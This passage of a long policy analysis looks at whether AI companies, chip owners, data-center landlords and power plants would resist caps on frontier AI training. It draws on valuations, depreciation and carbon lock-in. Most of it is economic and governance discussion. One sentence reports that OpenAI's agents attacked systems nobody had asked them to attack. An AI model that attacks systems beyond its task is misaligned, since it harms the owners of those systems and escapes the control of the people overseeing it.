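| Anthropic, expected at listing | $2 trillion | $68 billion | $131 billion (7%) | $340 billion (17%) |

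Between 76% and 95% of these valuations therefore depends on growth that has not happened yet. Some of that growth could come from selling existing models to more customers, rather than from new models. Peterson cites OpenAI's finding that the amount of text its models produced for established business customers roughly quadrupled between June 2025 and March 2026. But the models also improved during those months, so the figure cannot show how much growth would continue under a cap.

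A cap would also cut companies' costs. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* relays an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. The model is profitable, but the company loses money because it is already spending $1 billion on the next one. If training costs stopped rising, companies could collect the profits from their last generation of models.

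The evidence on individual models is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that GPT-5's gross profit over its four months as OpenAI's main model probably did not cover OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months before its launch. Under a cap, a model could stay in use much longer and have more time to recover its costs. But cheaper open-source models would also catch up, as Dubach warns.

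For these companies' shareholders, the loss could easily exceed the total invested. Anthropic raised $108 billion in three funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. A cap that reduced its $965 billion valuation by an eighth would cost shareholders about $120 billion. Most of that would be expected profit rather than money they had put in, but investors will still fight to protect it.

Anthropic's contracts make the problem worse, because its revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover its average yearly obligations through 2030. Peterson cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was noncancelable or payable regardless of use. A company in that position might treat even a mild cap as a threat to its survival.

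### Obstacles other than the industry

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI company influence; states refusing international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement; ways to evade monitoring of chips |
| Difficult | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; losing track of existing or new chips; training across many small sites; failed research restrictions; geopolitical changes |
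| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI; developing or releasing catastrophically dangerous models; releasing models that can operate on their own |

If these ratings are right, a government that wants to keep its options open should worry more about algorithms than about lobbyists. But Barnett does not define the three ratings or explain how he assigned them.

The "almost impossible" ratings have the best support. A model is a set of files, and even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. Researchers also cannot unlearn better algorithms. The hardware ratings have weaker support. Barnett writes that a wide spread of AI chips "might be effectively irreversible", yet the table rates losing track of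 existing chips as only "difficult".

The rating for company influence has almost no support. Barnett gives several reasons to expect AI companies to lobby hard but none to expect their influence to decline, and he offers no example of an industry that lost its power. A new government can ignore the last one's donors, so such influence is reversible in principle. Pierson's work on path dependence suggests that reversing it is harder in practice when a minority of legislators can block a change.

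Barnett says that people will notice the costs of restraint more as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, but that keeping existing models available would reduce those costs. Dependence on today's models is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a shutdown than to a training cap.

The ratings also measure only how hard an obstacle is to undo, not how much it blocks while it lasts. States' refusal to accept verification is also rated "reversible", but it could prevent a treaty even if every AI company supported one. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers ambitious global agreements unlikely and thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Competition between companies would also remain. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, competing laboratories still put half their compute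 into research after signing the White House accord.

A good reply from those who expect lock-in is that a temporary obstacle can do permanent damage. In Barnett's own table, company influence makes states more likely to refuse verification, and that refusal can lead to the development of catastrophically dangerous models. Companies might only need to delay limits while algorithms improve.

Delay could make limits on AI training harder to enforce. Roughly calculated, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 95,000 H100 chips busy for a month at 40% of their peak speed. Barnett's lowest estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, about 400 chips could train an equally capable model in a month. Inspectors would then have to find and monitor clusters of a few hundred chips, which are much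 easier to hide than a site with 95,000.

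## The case that AI companies could come to support limits

AI companies could support some limits. Some rules protect companies that have already built infrastructure from those that want to build later, and the existing owners may lobby for such rules as hard as they would fight a shutdown. DuPont, for example, made chemicals that damage the ozone layer but came to support the treaty that restricted them.

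### How a rule can benefit the companies it restricts

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of the most valuable things a government can give an industry is control over who else may enter it. Shaping regulation in this way is a form of regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

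*Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how the US agency overseeing offshore drilling accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. Capture can also happen without bribes, because lawmakers who know little about AI turn to AI companies for help writing the rules.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why such rules attract support from people with little in common. In his example, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that these alliances are not necessarily cynical, since people in an industry may share the campaigners' concerns. An AI company can have both motives if its staff fear the technology and its shareholders would profit from keeping rivals out.

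A rule can also help a company by burdening its rivals more than itself. If testing and security rules cost every frontier developer $200 million a year, Anthropic, with annual revenue of $68 billion, would spend 0.3% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with annual revenue of $400 million would spend half. Anthropic would gain overall if the rules kept such start-ups from taking more than $200 million a year of its profit.

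A cap on training could be worth much more. A hypothetical leading laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue might spend $20 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on developing better models, leaving $5 billion in profit. If a cap cut its development spending to $5 billion and its sales stayed the same, its profit would rise to $25 billion.

| Change in prices under the cap | Revenue | Profit |
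|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 20% fall | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| 40% fall | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% fall | $25 billion | $0 |

The laboratory gains from the cap unless prices fall by more than 40%. Prices would fall if rivals caught up, so the laboratory has a reason to want a rule that also keeps them from catching up. Grandfathering, which means exempting existing assets from a new rule or giving their owners the first permits, could hold rivals back. If a government banned new training sites but let existing ones operate, the owners of existing sites could charge more because nobody could add to the supply.

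The example leaves out expected growth, which accounts for most of what investors have paid for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their shareholders might prefer to continue an expensive race even if stopping would be profitable.

### Who would gain and who would lose

The likely effects differ a lot between companies, and between a rule that requires tests before release and a cap on training.

| | Mandatory testing | Cap on training |
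|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | Small cost, and fewer newcomers | Lower costs and a secure position, but less growth |
| Laboratories just behind | Small cost if a large company owns them | Can catch up to the cap but never overtake |
| Chip makers | Little change | Fewer sales of new chips |
| Cloud companies | Little change | Less rent from research, unless the rule also makes computing scarce |
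| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Cannot recall a model that later fails a test | More time to match the best closed models |
| Start-ups that train large models | High cost for their size | Cannot win by building something better |
| Start-ups that use other companies' models | Possible delays to new models | Cheaper models, but fewer improvements |

Chip makers have the clearest reason to oppose a cap. A laboratory can profit from chips it already owns, but Nvidia has been paid for those and needs to sell more. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the main dissenter when other industry leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. Huang and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have also disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

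Small developers worry about who writes the rules. In August 2026 the White House discussed regulating frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government had not made its rulebook public.

Google's and Meta's positions are harder to predict, because each company owns both data centers and a frontier laboratory. For instance, a cap could help Google's cloud business by stopping Anthropic from building its own competing capacity, but it could also deny Google's laboratory the chance to take the lead.

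### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has asked for more regulation than its main rivals have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He proposed that qualified outsiders test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The proposal would restrict releases but let companies keep training.

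By September Amodei wanted training to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
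- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right." *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days later President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work.

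The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, followed on September 29. The idea came out of a conversation involving Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Trump promised on the same day not to "stifle" AI.

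The signatories could agree to the accord partly because it committed them to little. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord does mention possible future laws, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

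On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

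The bill was weaker in at least two ways than what Amodei himself had proposed in his June essay. He wanted the government either to test models itself or to authorize and inspect the private testers, and he would have let it block a model for "unacceptable risks", a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe.

Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. As Parekh summarizes the proposal, the government or licensed testers could block a company's internal training as well as its releases, and companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

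These last proposals would limit frontier AI, but audits alone would not. Altman's specific promise in September concerned evaluators, and OpenAI has since announced agreements with four outside assessors. Those agreements show that OpenAI accepts scrutiny, but they are not evidence that it would accept a cap. Even Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would not support a treaty that halted it.

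### Sincere concern, a search for advantage, or cheap talk

A company that sincerely wants limits should be willing to accept their disadvantages before its rivals do, and Anthropic has done some of this. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.

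Amodei announced a six-week delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, when he had new shareholders to answer to. He says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up about half of it.

But Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors expected the measures to cost little or to help the company. One morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic also calls its measures experiments, so it can end them whenever it likes.

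Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this commitment almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, the waits would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt a wait of 60 to 90 days on its own.

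That refusal doesn't prove insincerity. A chief executive who believed a less careful rival would take the lead might support a long wait for everyone but only a short one for his own company alone. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it let an outsider stop its training, or supported a law that burdened it more than its competitors.

Some critics who otherwise disagree with each other suspect that AI companies call for limits to gain an advantage. Sacks says Amodei's strategy is regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026), and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that only rich companies could afford the regulation Amodei wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much friendlier to regulation but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. In a reply to an investor on X,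 Amodei said that regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution are not the only options.

A bill's details are better evidence of this motive than an essay is. A company seeking advantage would want a threshold low enough to cover small rivals, permits for existing owners, and a national law that blocked stricter state laws. It would also resist amendments that moved the burden from newcomers to leaders. Amodei's November proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups until they become serious competitors. The leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, but it didn't require the strict licensing that would make entry difficult. It looks more like an attempt to keep Anthropic's burden light than to shut out competitors.

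Musk's three words closely fit what economists call "cheap talk", meaning statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making. Grech noted on September 17 that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea since Trump rejected it. Musk had also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, and he launched xAI the same year.

Non-binding public statements can still be useful if companies want to slow down together. Suppose two laboratories each value slowing together at 3 and racing each other at 1. If racing while the other slows is worth 2, each prefers to slow down once it trusts the other to do so, and public statements may build that trust. If it is worth 4, each does better by racing even if it trusts the other to slow down, and only a binding rule will help. Companies have commercial reasons to get ahead, which suggests that the second case is closer to the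 truth, although a chief executive who fears the outcome enough could be in the first.

AI companies' stated support for limits will be tested when Congress is close to passing a specific one. Companies that meant what they said would testify for it and accept the cost to their business, while the others would stay silent, ask for more study, or leave the opposition to trade associations and to super PACs, the political committees that rival AI companies already fund.

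Amodei could both fear AI and prefer the version of a law that suits Anthropic. That preference would matter more to a government when it drafts the law than when it decides whether to have one.

### Support may last only as long as the lead

A cap tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, so it appeals most to the leader. If a rival catches up, the former leader no longer has an advantage to protect and may want to race again. A company that has fallen behind may want to slow the others while it catches up, then lose interest once it has.

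Amodei's record fits this pattern, but it also fits his own explanation. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers how to control stronger ones. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI at the time. A clearer test would be whether he still wants a speed limit if Anthropic loses its lead.

The design of a speed limit affects who supports it. If the waiting period applies only to models that set a new record, only the leader has to wait, and a rival three months behind could catch up during a 90-day wait. If every company must wait after each of its own new models, they all slow down and the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so for now only Anthropic is delayed. The leader's support for a law written the same way would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain an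 advantage, but the law would also give the leader a reason to withdraw that support.

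## How long chips, buildings and power plants tie up their owners

Companies have the most reason to fight a limit when their assets could still earn money for years. AI chips may do so for only a few years, while the buildings and power plants that serve them can last for decades. But the owner of a long-lived asset has a reason to defend frontier AI only if the asset would earn less without it.

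### Accounting, physical and economic life

A company spreads the cost of a machine over its accounting life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In an example from Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), a $40,000 chip with a four-year accounting life adds $10,000 a year to reported costs. With an eight-year life, the charge would be $5,000, and the company would report higher profits from the same chip. A machine also has a physical life, which ends when it breaks down, and an economic life, which ends when using it no longer pays.

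| Asset | Accounting life | Physical life | Economic life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5 to 6 years at most large companies | At least 7 to 9 years | Disputed, from about 3 years to more than 6 |
| Networking equipment | Usually the same as servers | About 7 to 10 years | Until new chips need faster connections |
| Cooling | About 10 to 20 years | About 15 to 25 years | Until new chips produce too much heat for it |
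| Buildings | 25 years at Microsoft | 40 years or more | As long as the site has power and suits new chips |
| Leases | The length of the contract, historically 10 to 15 years | None | The tenant owes rent until the lease ends |
| Gas turbines | About 25 to 40 years | About 30 to 40 years | Until other power is cheaper |
| Nuclear plants | About 40 to 60 years | About 60 to 80 years | Until repairs cost more than the power earns |
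| Transmission lines | About 40 to 60 years | 50 years or more | Nearly as long as they stand, if the area still needs power |

The figures for networking, cooling and power equipment are rough norms, and individual assets vary widely.

Large technology companies used to assume that servers lasted three or four years and now mostly assume five or six (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Microsoft went from four years to six in its 2023 fiscal year, according to Hudson Labs, which analyzes company filings. Meta's latest increase, to five and a half years, took effect in January 2025 and cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion (Hudson Labs, *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*).

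Amazon did the opposite in the same month, shortening the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five. This added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It had also just taken a charge of about $920 million for retiring some equipment early. Amazon's explanation, quoted in the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, was that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

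Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was raising the accounting life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, based on its experience with them. Most of that experience comes from ordinary cloud computing. Rajgopal points out that new AI chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so a building designed for this year's chips may not suit those of 2040. The change also moved some future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure, so Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion without planning to build less.

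### The dispute over how long chips last

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, said in late 2025 that technology companies were exaggerating the life of their chips. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would hide $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, so Burry thinks each generation loses its value sooner than the companies' accounts assume (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

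Cooper doesn't think the estimates are unreasonable. Two companies can keep the same chip for different periods, so Amazon and Meta could both be right. A company that assumes too long a life will have to report a loss later, which gives executives a reason to be realistic. (That reason is weaker for executives who expect to have left by then.) But Cooper accepts that depreciation in the early years may well be too low, because US rules let companies group short-lived and long-lived parts of an asset together.

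In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) traces the claim that heavily used AI chips last one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet employee. Another common figure, a 9% yearly failure rate, comes from a training run at Meta on 16,384 H100 chips. But Meta counted interruptions rather than permanent failures, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

Chips seem to need replacing only rarely. Zeoli cites a US supercomputing center that replaced 0.36% of its A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% of its H100s per year, but those rates are based on only six broken chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older chips at over 80% of capacity for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error. Google and Microsoft kept some chip models in their clouds until seven to nine years after launch and withdrew them while they still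 worked.

Physical failure is therefore a poor argument for a three-year life, and falling rents are a better one. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 but only $1.70 on one-year contracts in October 2025, just before Burry made his accusation. The price rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

Duprey reports that rents for some older chips have kept rising as new ones arrive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that customers were using all the company's chips in every cloud it supplies, and she expected the chip shortage to last at least through Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year. But high rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what rents will be after it. Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older chips.

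The disagreement is partly about what "obsolete" means. Fortune (2026) reported that an analyst named Brightman considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, a share of its purchase price and the cost of the money tied up in it. That test is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner who has already paid for one will keep using it as long as its revenue exceeds its running costs.

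By Zeoli's figures, a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. If it is busy 70% of the time, it earns its owner $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs. The owner would lose that income if the government switched the chip off, even though Brightman might have written it off years ago.

Resale prices do little to settle the dispute. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that owners rarely move a rack of chips once they have installed it, and that the loan agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business. This weakens an owner's threat to take its chips abroad. It also means that an owner hurt by a limit could not easily sell its chips and would usually have to find another customer for its computing time.

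The accounting matters for limits mainly because it changes the losses companies would report. Suppose a limit made a chip worthless three years after it was bought for $40,000. A company that depreciates chips evenly over six years would report a loss of $20,000, while one that does so over four years would report $10,000. Both would lose the same future income, but the first could show the public a loss twice as large.

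### How quickly an owner's stake shrinks

Zeoli calculates what an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned after running costs. It made $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At the 2026 contract price it would make about $12,000 in each of the next three years, bringing the six-year total to about $101,000.

The owner recovered the $40,000 purchase price in about 17 months. The amount the owner could lose in a shutdown also fell quickly, from $101,000 at purchase to about $51,000 after two years and $24,000 after four. The owner was lucky that rents in 2023 were exceptionally high. If the chip had rented for $2.35 an hour from the first day, recovering the purchase price would have taken three years and four months.

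A training cap would take away less of the owner's income, and less still as the chip ages. Duprey notes that older chips can still be economical for inference, small research projects and adapting existing models. Once a chip is used for such work, its income no longer depends on frontier training, so its owner could keep most of the remaining income under a cap.

Lenders also get their money back early. Zeoli says that loans secured on AI chips usually require repayment within three to five years, while the customer renting the chips is still under contract. If a government gave five years' notice of a shutdown, most of today's chip lenders would be repaid before it began.

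### How quickly the stock of chips turns over

A company that keeps buying chips owns chips of different ages. Suppose it buys $1 billion of chips in one year and doubles its purchases every year until it buys $16 billion in the fifth. If chips last five years, it then owns chips that cost $31 billion, and chips less than a year old account for 52% of that cost.

If the company then stops buying, only the $1 billion batch retires in the first year, so 97% of the stock remains. The $2 billion batch retires in the second year, which leaves 90%. After four years only the $16 billion batch is left, or 52% of the stock, and it retires a year later.

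| Purchases before the stop | Under a year old | Left after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Growing by 50% a year | 38% | 92% | 81% | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| Doubling every year | 52% | 97% | 90% | 77% | 52% | 0% |
| Doubling, with chips improving by 40% a year | 65% | 99% | 96% | 88% | 65% | 0% |

The last row measures the stock by computing capacity and assumes that each year's chips do 40% more work per dollar. For comparison, Microsoft says its newest chip gives 30% better performance per dollar than the latest of its other hardware. Because chips improve, the newest batch, which retires last, makes up an even larger share of the total.

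The industry's growth is probably between 50% and 100%. The four largest spenders are set to raise their capital expenditure by about 80% in 2026, although that figure includes buildings and higher prices.

Chips would probably also stay in use for longer than five years if nobody could buy new ones, because owners mostly replace working chips to get better ones. If chips lasted eight years and purchases had doubled every year, 88% of the stock would remain five years after buying stopped.

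### What short-lived chips mean for limits

A ban on new chips would therefore be a slow way to stop frontier training. At the end of 2025 Anthropic probably had about ten times the chips it would need to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, so it could lose half of them and still train models of that size. A government that wanted to stop such training soon would have to restrict the use of chips that companies already own, and that restriction would meet the most resistance.

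A rule that applied only to new chips would work much faster, as long as companies kept buying. For example, a government could require every new chip to carry a device that reports large training runs. If purchases continued to double, chips with the device would make up 52% of the stock after one year, 77% after two, 90% after three and all of it after five. If purchases stayed constant, the share would be only 20% after one year and 40% after two.

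Owners would have little reason to fight such a rule to protect chips they had already bought, because it would exempt those chips. But companies could train on the old chips without monitoring for several years, and they might rush to buy more before the rule began. The rule would also work best during a boom, when companies and politicians are probably least interested in restraint.

But short-lived chips also force companies to keep investing. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a continuous cycle of modernizing and depreciating the company's hardware (S&P Global, 2025). Rajgopal uses Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the amount a company must spend to keep its competitive position. This spending can exceed depreciation, because a rival with newer chips can sell computing more cheaply even if the old chips still work.

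Ignoring changes in price, the company with $31 billion of chips would need to replace only $1 billion of them in the first year to keep its stock of chips the same size, then $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion in the next four years. Its interest in being allowed to buy chips therefore grows as its interest in the old ones runs out.

Its stake doesn't disappear in between, either. Zeoli calculates that if the number of chips grows by 50% a year and each lasts six years, the average chip is less than two years old. At that age, the H100 in the earlier example still had about half its earnings to come. Unless buying slows down first, there won't be a year when everyone's chips are old and nobody minds a limit.

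Chip makers would suffer most from a rule that stopped the stock of chips from growing. If the company could only replace the chips it retired, its purchases would fall by 94%, from $16 billion to $1 billion. If it had been buying the same amount every year, the rule would not reduce its purchases. During a boom, nearly all of a chip maker's sales depend on its customers being allowed to expand.

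The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let companies keep buying chips for monitored sites. That should provoke less opposition than a ban on purchases, because companies could still replace old chips and add new ones for inference. But they would probably want fewer chips, since the agreement would bar them from the research that now uses most of Anthropic's computing.

### Whether buildings need frontier AI

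A data center building can outlast several generations of chips, so someone has to keep it in use. US data center leases historically ran for 10 to 15 years. The credit rating agency Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that AI has shortened leases to match the life of the chips, with options for tenants to renew. To persuade landlords to accept these terms, tenants often give a large guarantee that doesn't appear on their balance sheets. Hyperscalers may therefore carry more risk than their reported lease commitments show.

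Companies still sign long leases. In June 2025 Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers, with terms of up to 20 years. A year later the total was $329.1 billion, according to *Microsoft: Cloud and AI revenue accelerating*, a newsletter's summary of the company's results. If chips last five or six years, a tenant needs to buy three or four generations of them to make full use of a 20-year lease. This gives the tenant another reason to oppose limits on buying chips, though it could use them for work other than training frontier models.

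Microsoft could probably fill most of its buildings without frontier training. It says that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI companies, and that demand exceeds its capacity. Some of those customers use frontier models through Microsoft's cloud, but they mostly need models that already exist.

The buildings at greatest risk are large, remote campuses. S&P Global says AI companies put their biggest sites in outlying areas and smaller ones near cities, where they can answer users faster. Some of the large sites could sit empty if the industry moves from training to inference, though cloud companies could rent them to smaller businesses whose work can tolerate a short delay.

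Ordinary computing may not need all the power and cooling that such a campus provides. S&P Global says that AI chips can use five to eight times as much energy as typical chips. To use the same amount of power, an owner would need five to eight times as many ordinary chips, and the building might not have room for them. The owner could still run a profitable data center there, but would have paid for capacity it didn't need.

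### Whether power plants need frontier AI

Electricity has many more uses than AI chips do. S&P Global expects electric cars, heating and manufacturing to increase demand, which should help keep utilities from being left with too much capacity. A factory could take over a data center's grid connection, and a power plant on the grid could supply households.

Suppose a gas plant sells power to an AI campus for $80 per megawatt-hour and spends $35 on fuel and upkeep. If the campus closed and the plant had to sell to the grid for $50, its margin would fall from $45 to $15. The plant would stay open, but its owner would have $30 per megawatt-hour to gain from keeping the campus open. If the campus switched from training to inference and used as much power as before, the owner would lose nothing.

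Some power plants couldn't easily switch to other customers. Regulators in several places require new AI data centers to bring their own power supply, and a plant that serves only one campus can't supply households until someone connects it to the grid. The connection would be worth paying for in a crowded area, where other customers already wait years for power, but in a remote area it might cost more than the electricity is worth.

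The long queue for power also makes AI companies look easier for a utility to replace than they are. By February 2025, data center companies had asked the utility Dominion Energy Virginia for 40.2 gigawatts of connections, nearly twice as much as seven months earlier. If one company dropped out, another would take its place, but a limit that affected all AI companies would shrink the whole queue at once, and factories and households would take years to use that much power.

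Construction times create a further risk for power companies. S&P Global estimates that a data center takes 12 to 14 months to build once permitted, whereas a gas plant commonly takes about six years from planning to completion. An AI company can cancel its next data center within months, when the power company may already be halfway through building a plant meant to serve it.

A gas plant planned now might open in 2032 and run into the 2060s. S&P Global expects growth in US data centers to slow in the mid-2030s, as the industry moves from training giant models to training smaller ones and to inference. So even without limits on frontier AI, the plant's investors need customers other than frontier training for most of its life.

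## How fossil-fuel companies and other established industries resisted regulation

Fossil-fuel companies have faced calls to limit carbon emissions for more than thirty years, and researchers have studied their resistance unusually closely. This history partly supports each view about AI. Owners of coal, oil and gas assets did delay limits, but the best estimate of their lobbying's effect on one major US bill is smaller than their reputation suggests. Some large companies lobbied for that bill because they expected to profit from it.

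### Carbon lock-in

In the 1990s, engineers kept finding ways to save energy that also seemed to save money, but companies were slow to adopt them. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial countries had organized themselves so thoroughly around fossil fuels that another fossil-fuel investment was usually easier than any alternative. He called this carbon lock-in.

He calls the thing that resists change a "techno-institutional complex", meaning a large technology and the companies, regulators, lenders, schools and associations that have grown up around it. In US electricity, for example, regulators approve a new power plant, and the extra supply makes electricity cheaper and more reliable. Customers then use more of it and inventors design new appliances, so regulators see demand rising and approve another plant. Roads grew in a similar way, because drivers paid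 fuel taxes, governments spent the taxes on roads, and the new roads attracted more drivers.

The complex also includes groups that own no part of the technology. Universities set up departments of highway engineering, and makers of cement, rubber and paving brick lobbied Congress for roads. Unruh points out that the US government sued General Motors for antitrust violations while it kept building the roads that General Motors' cars needed. Likewise, a government that sues an AI company may still want the AI industry to grow.

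Railways replaced canals and trucks replaced railways, and Unruh concluded that a techno-institutional complex can delay its replacement but not prevent it. In a 2002 follow-up, he argued that escaping carbon lock-in may require pressure from outside the system.

Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, divide the problem into three types:

- Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from long-lived equipment such as power plants, and from pipelines and refineries that would be nearly useless without fossil fuels.
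- Institutional lock-in comes from laws, agencies and subsidies. Powerful groups usually create it on purpose, because they want rules that will outlast the current government.
- Behavioral lock-in comes from habits and social norms, such as driving to work.

Institutional lock-in can also protect a reform. Germany passed a law that rewarded investment in renewable power, and traditional power companies lobbied to overturn it. When they failed, investors became more confident that the law would last, and renewable power grew even faster. A limit on frontier AI could gain strength in the same way if it survived its first serious challenge.

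Countries can also respond very differently to the same shock. France invested heavily in nuclear power after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, and nuclear's share of its electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. In Britain the share rose only from 12% to 19%.

### Measuring lock-in by asset

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) used four measures to identify which assets are hardest to replace, including how long the equipment lasts, how much carbon dioxide it will emit over its life beyond what a path to 2°C of warming would allow, and the carbon price at which replacing it early would be cheaper than continuing to run it.

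| Asset | Typical life | Excess emissions from equipment installed 2015–2030 | Carbon price needed for early replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 45 years | 200 billion tonnes | About $30 a tonne |
| Gas power plants | Decades | 25 billion tonnes | About $20 a tonne |
| Gasoline and diesel cars | About 15 years | 14 billion tonnes | Over $1,000 a tonne |

The fourth measure stands in for political and social support. Erickson divides a technology's expected market share on a high-carbon path by its share on a low-carbon path. Coal power would have 44% of the market on the high-carbon path and 23% on the other, which gives a score of 1.9. The measure is crude, and Erickson suggests that campaign contributions or jobs could be better indicators of political power in a local study.

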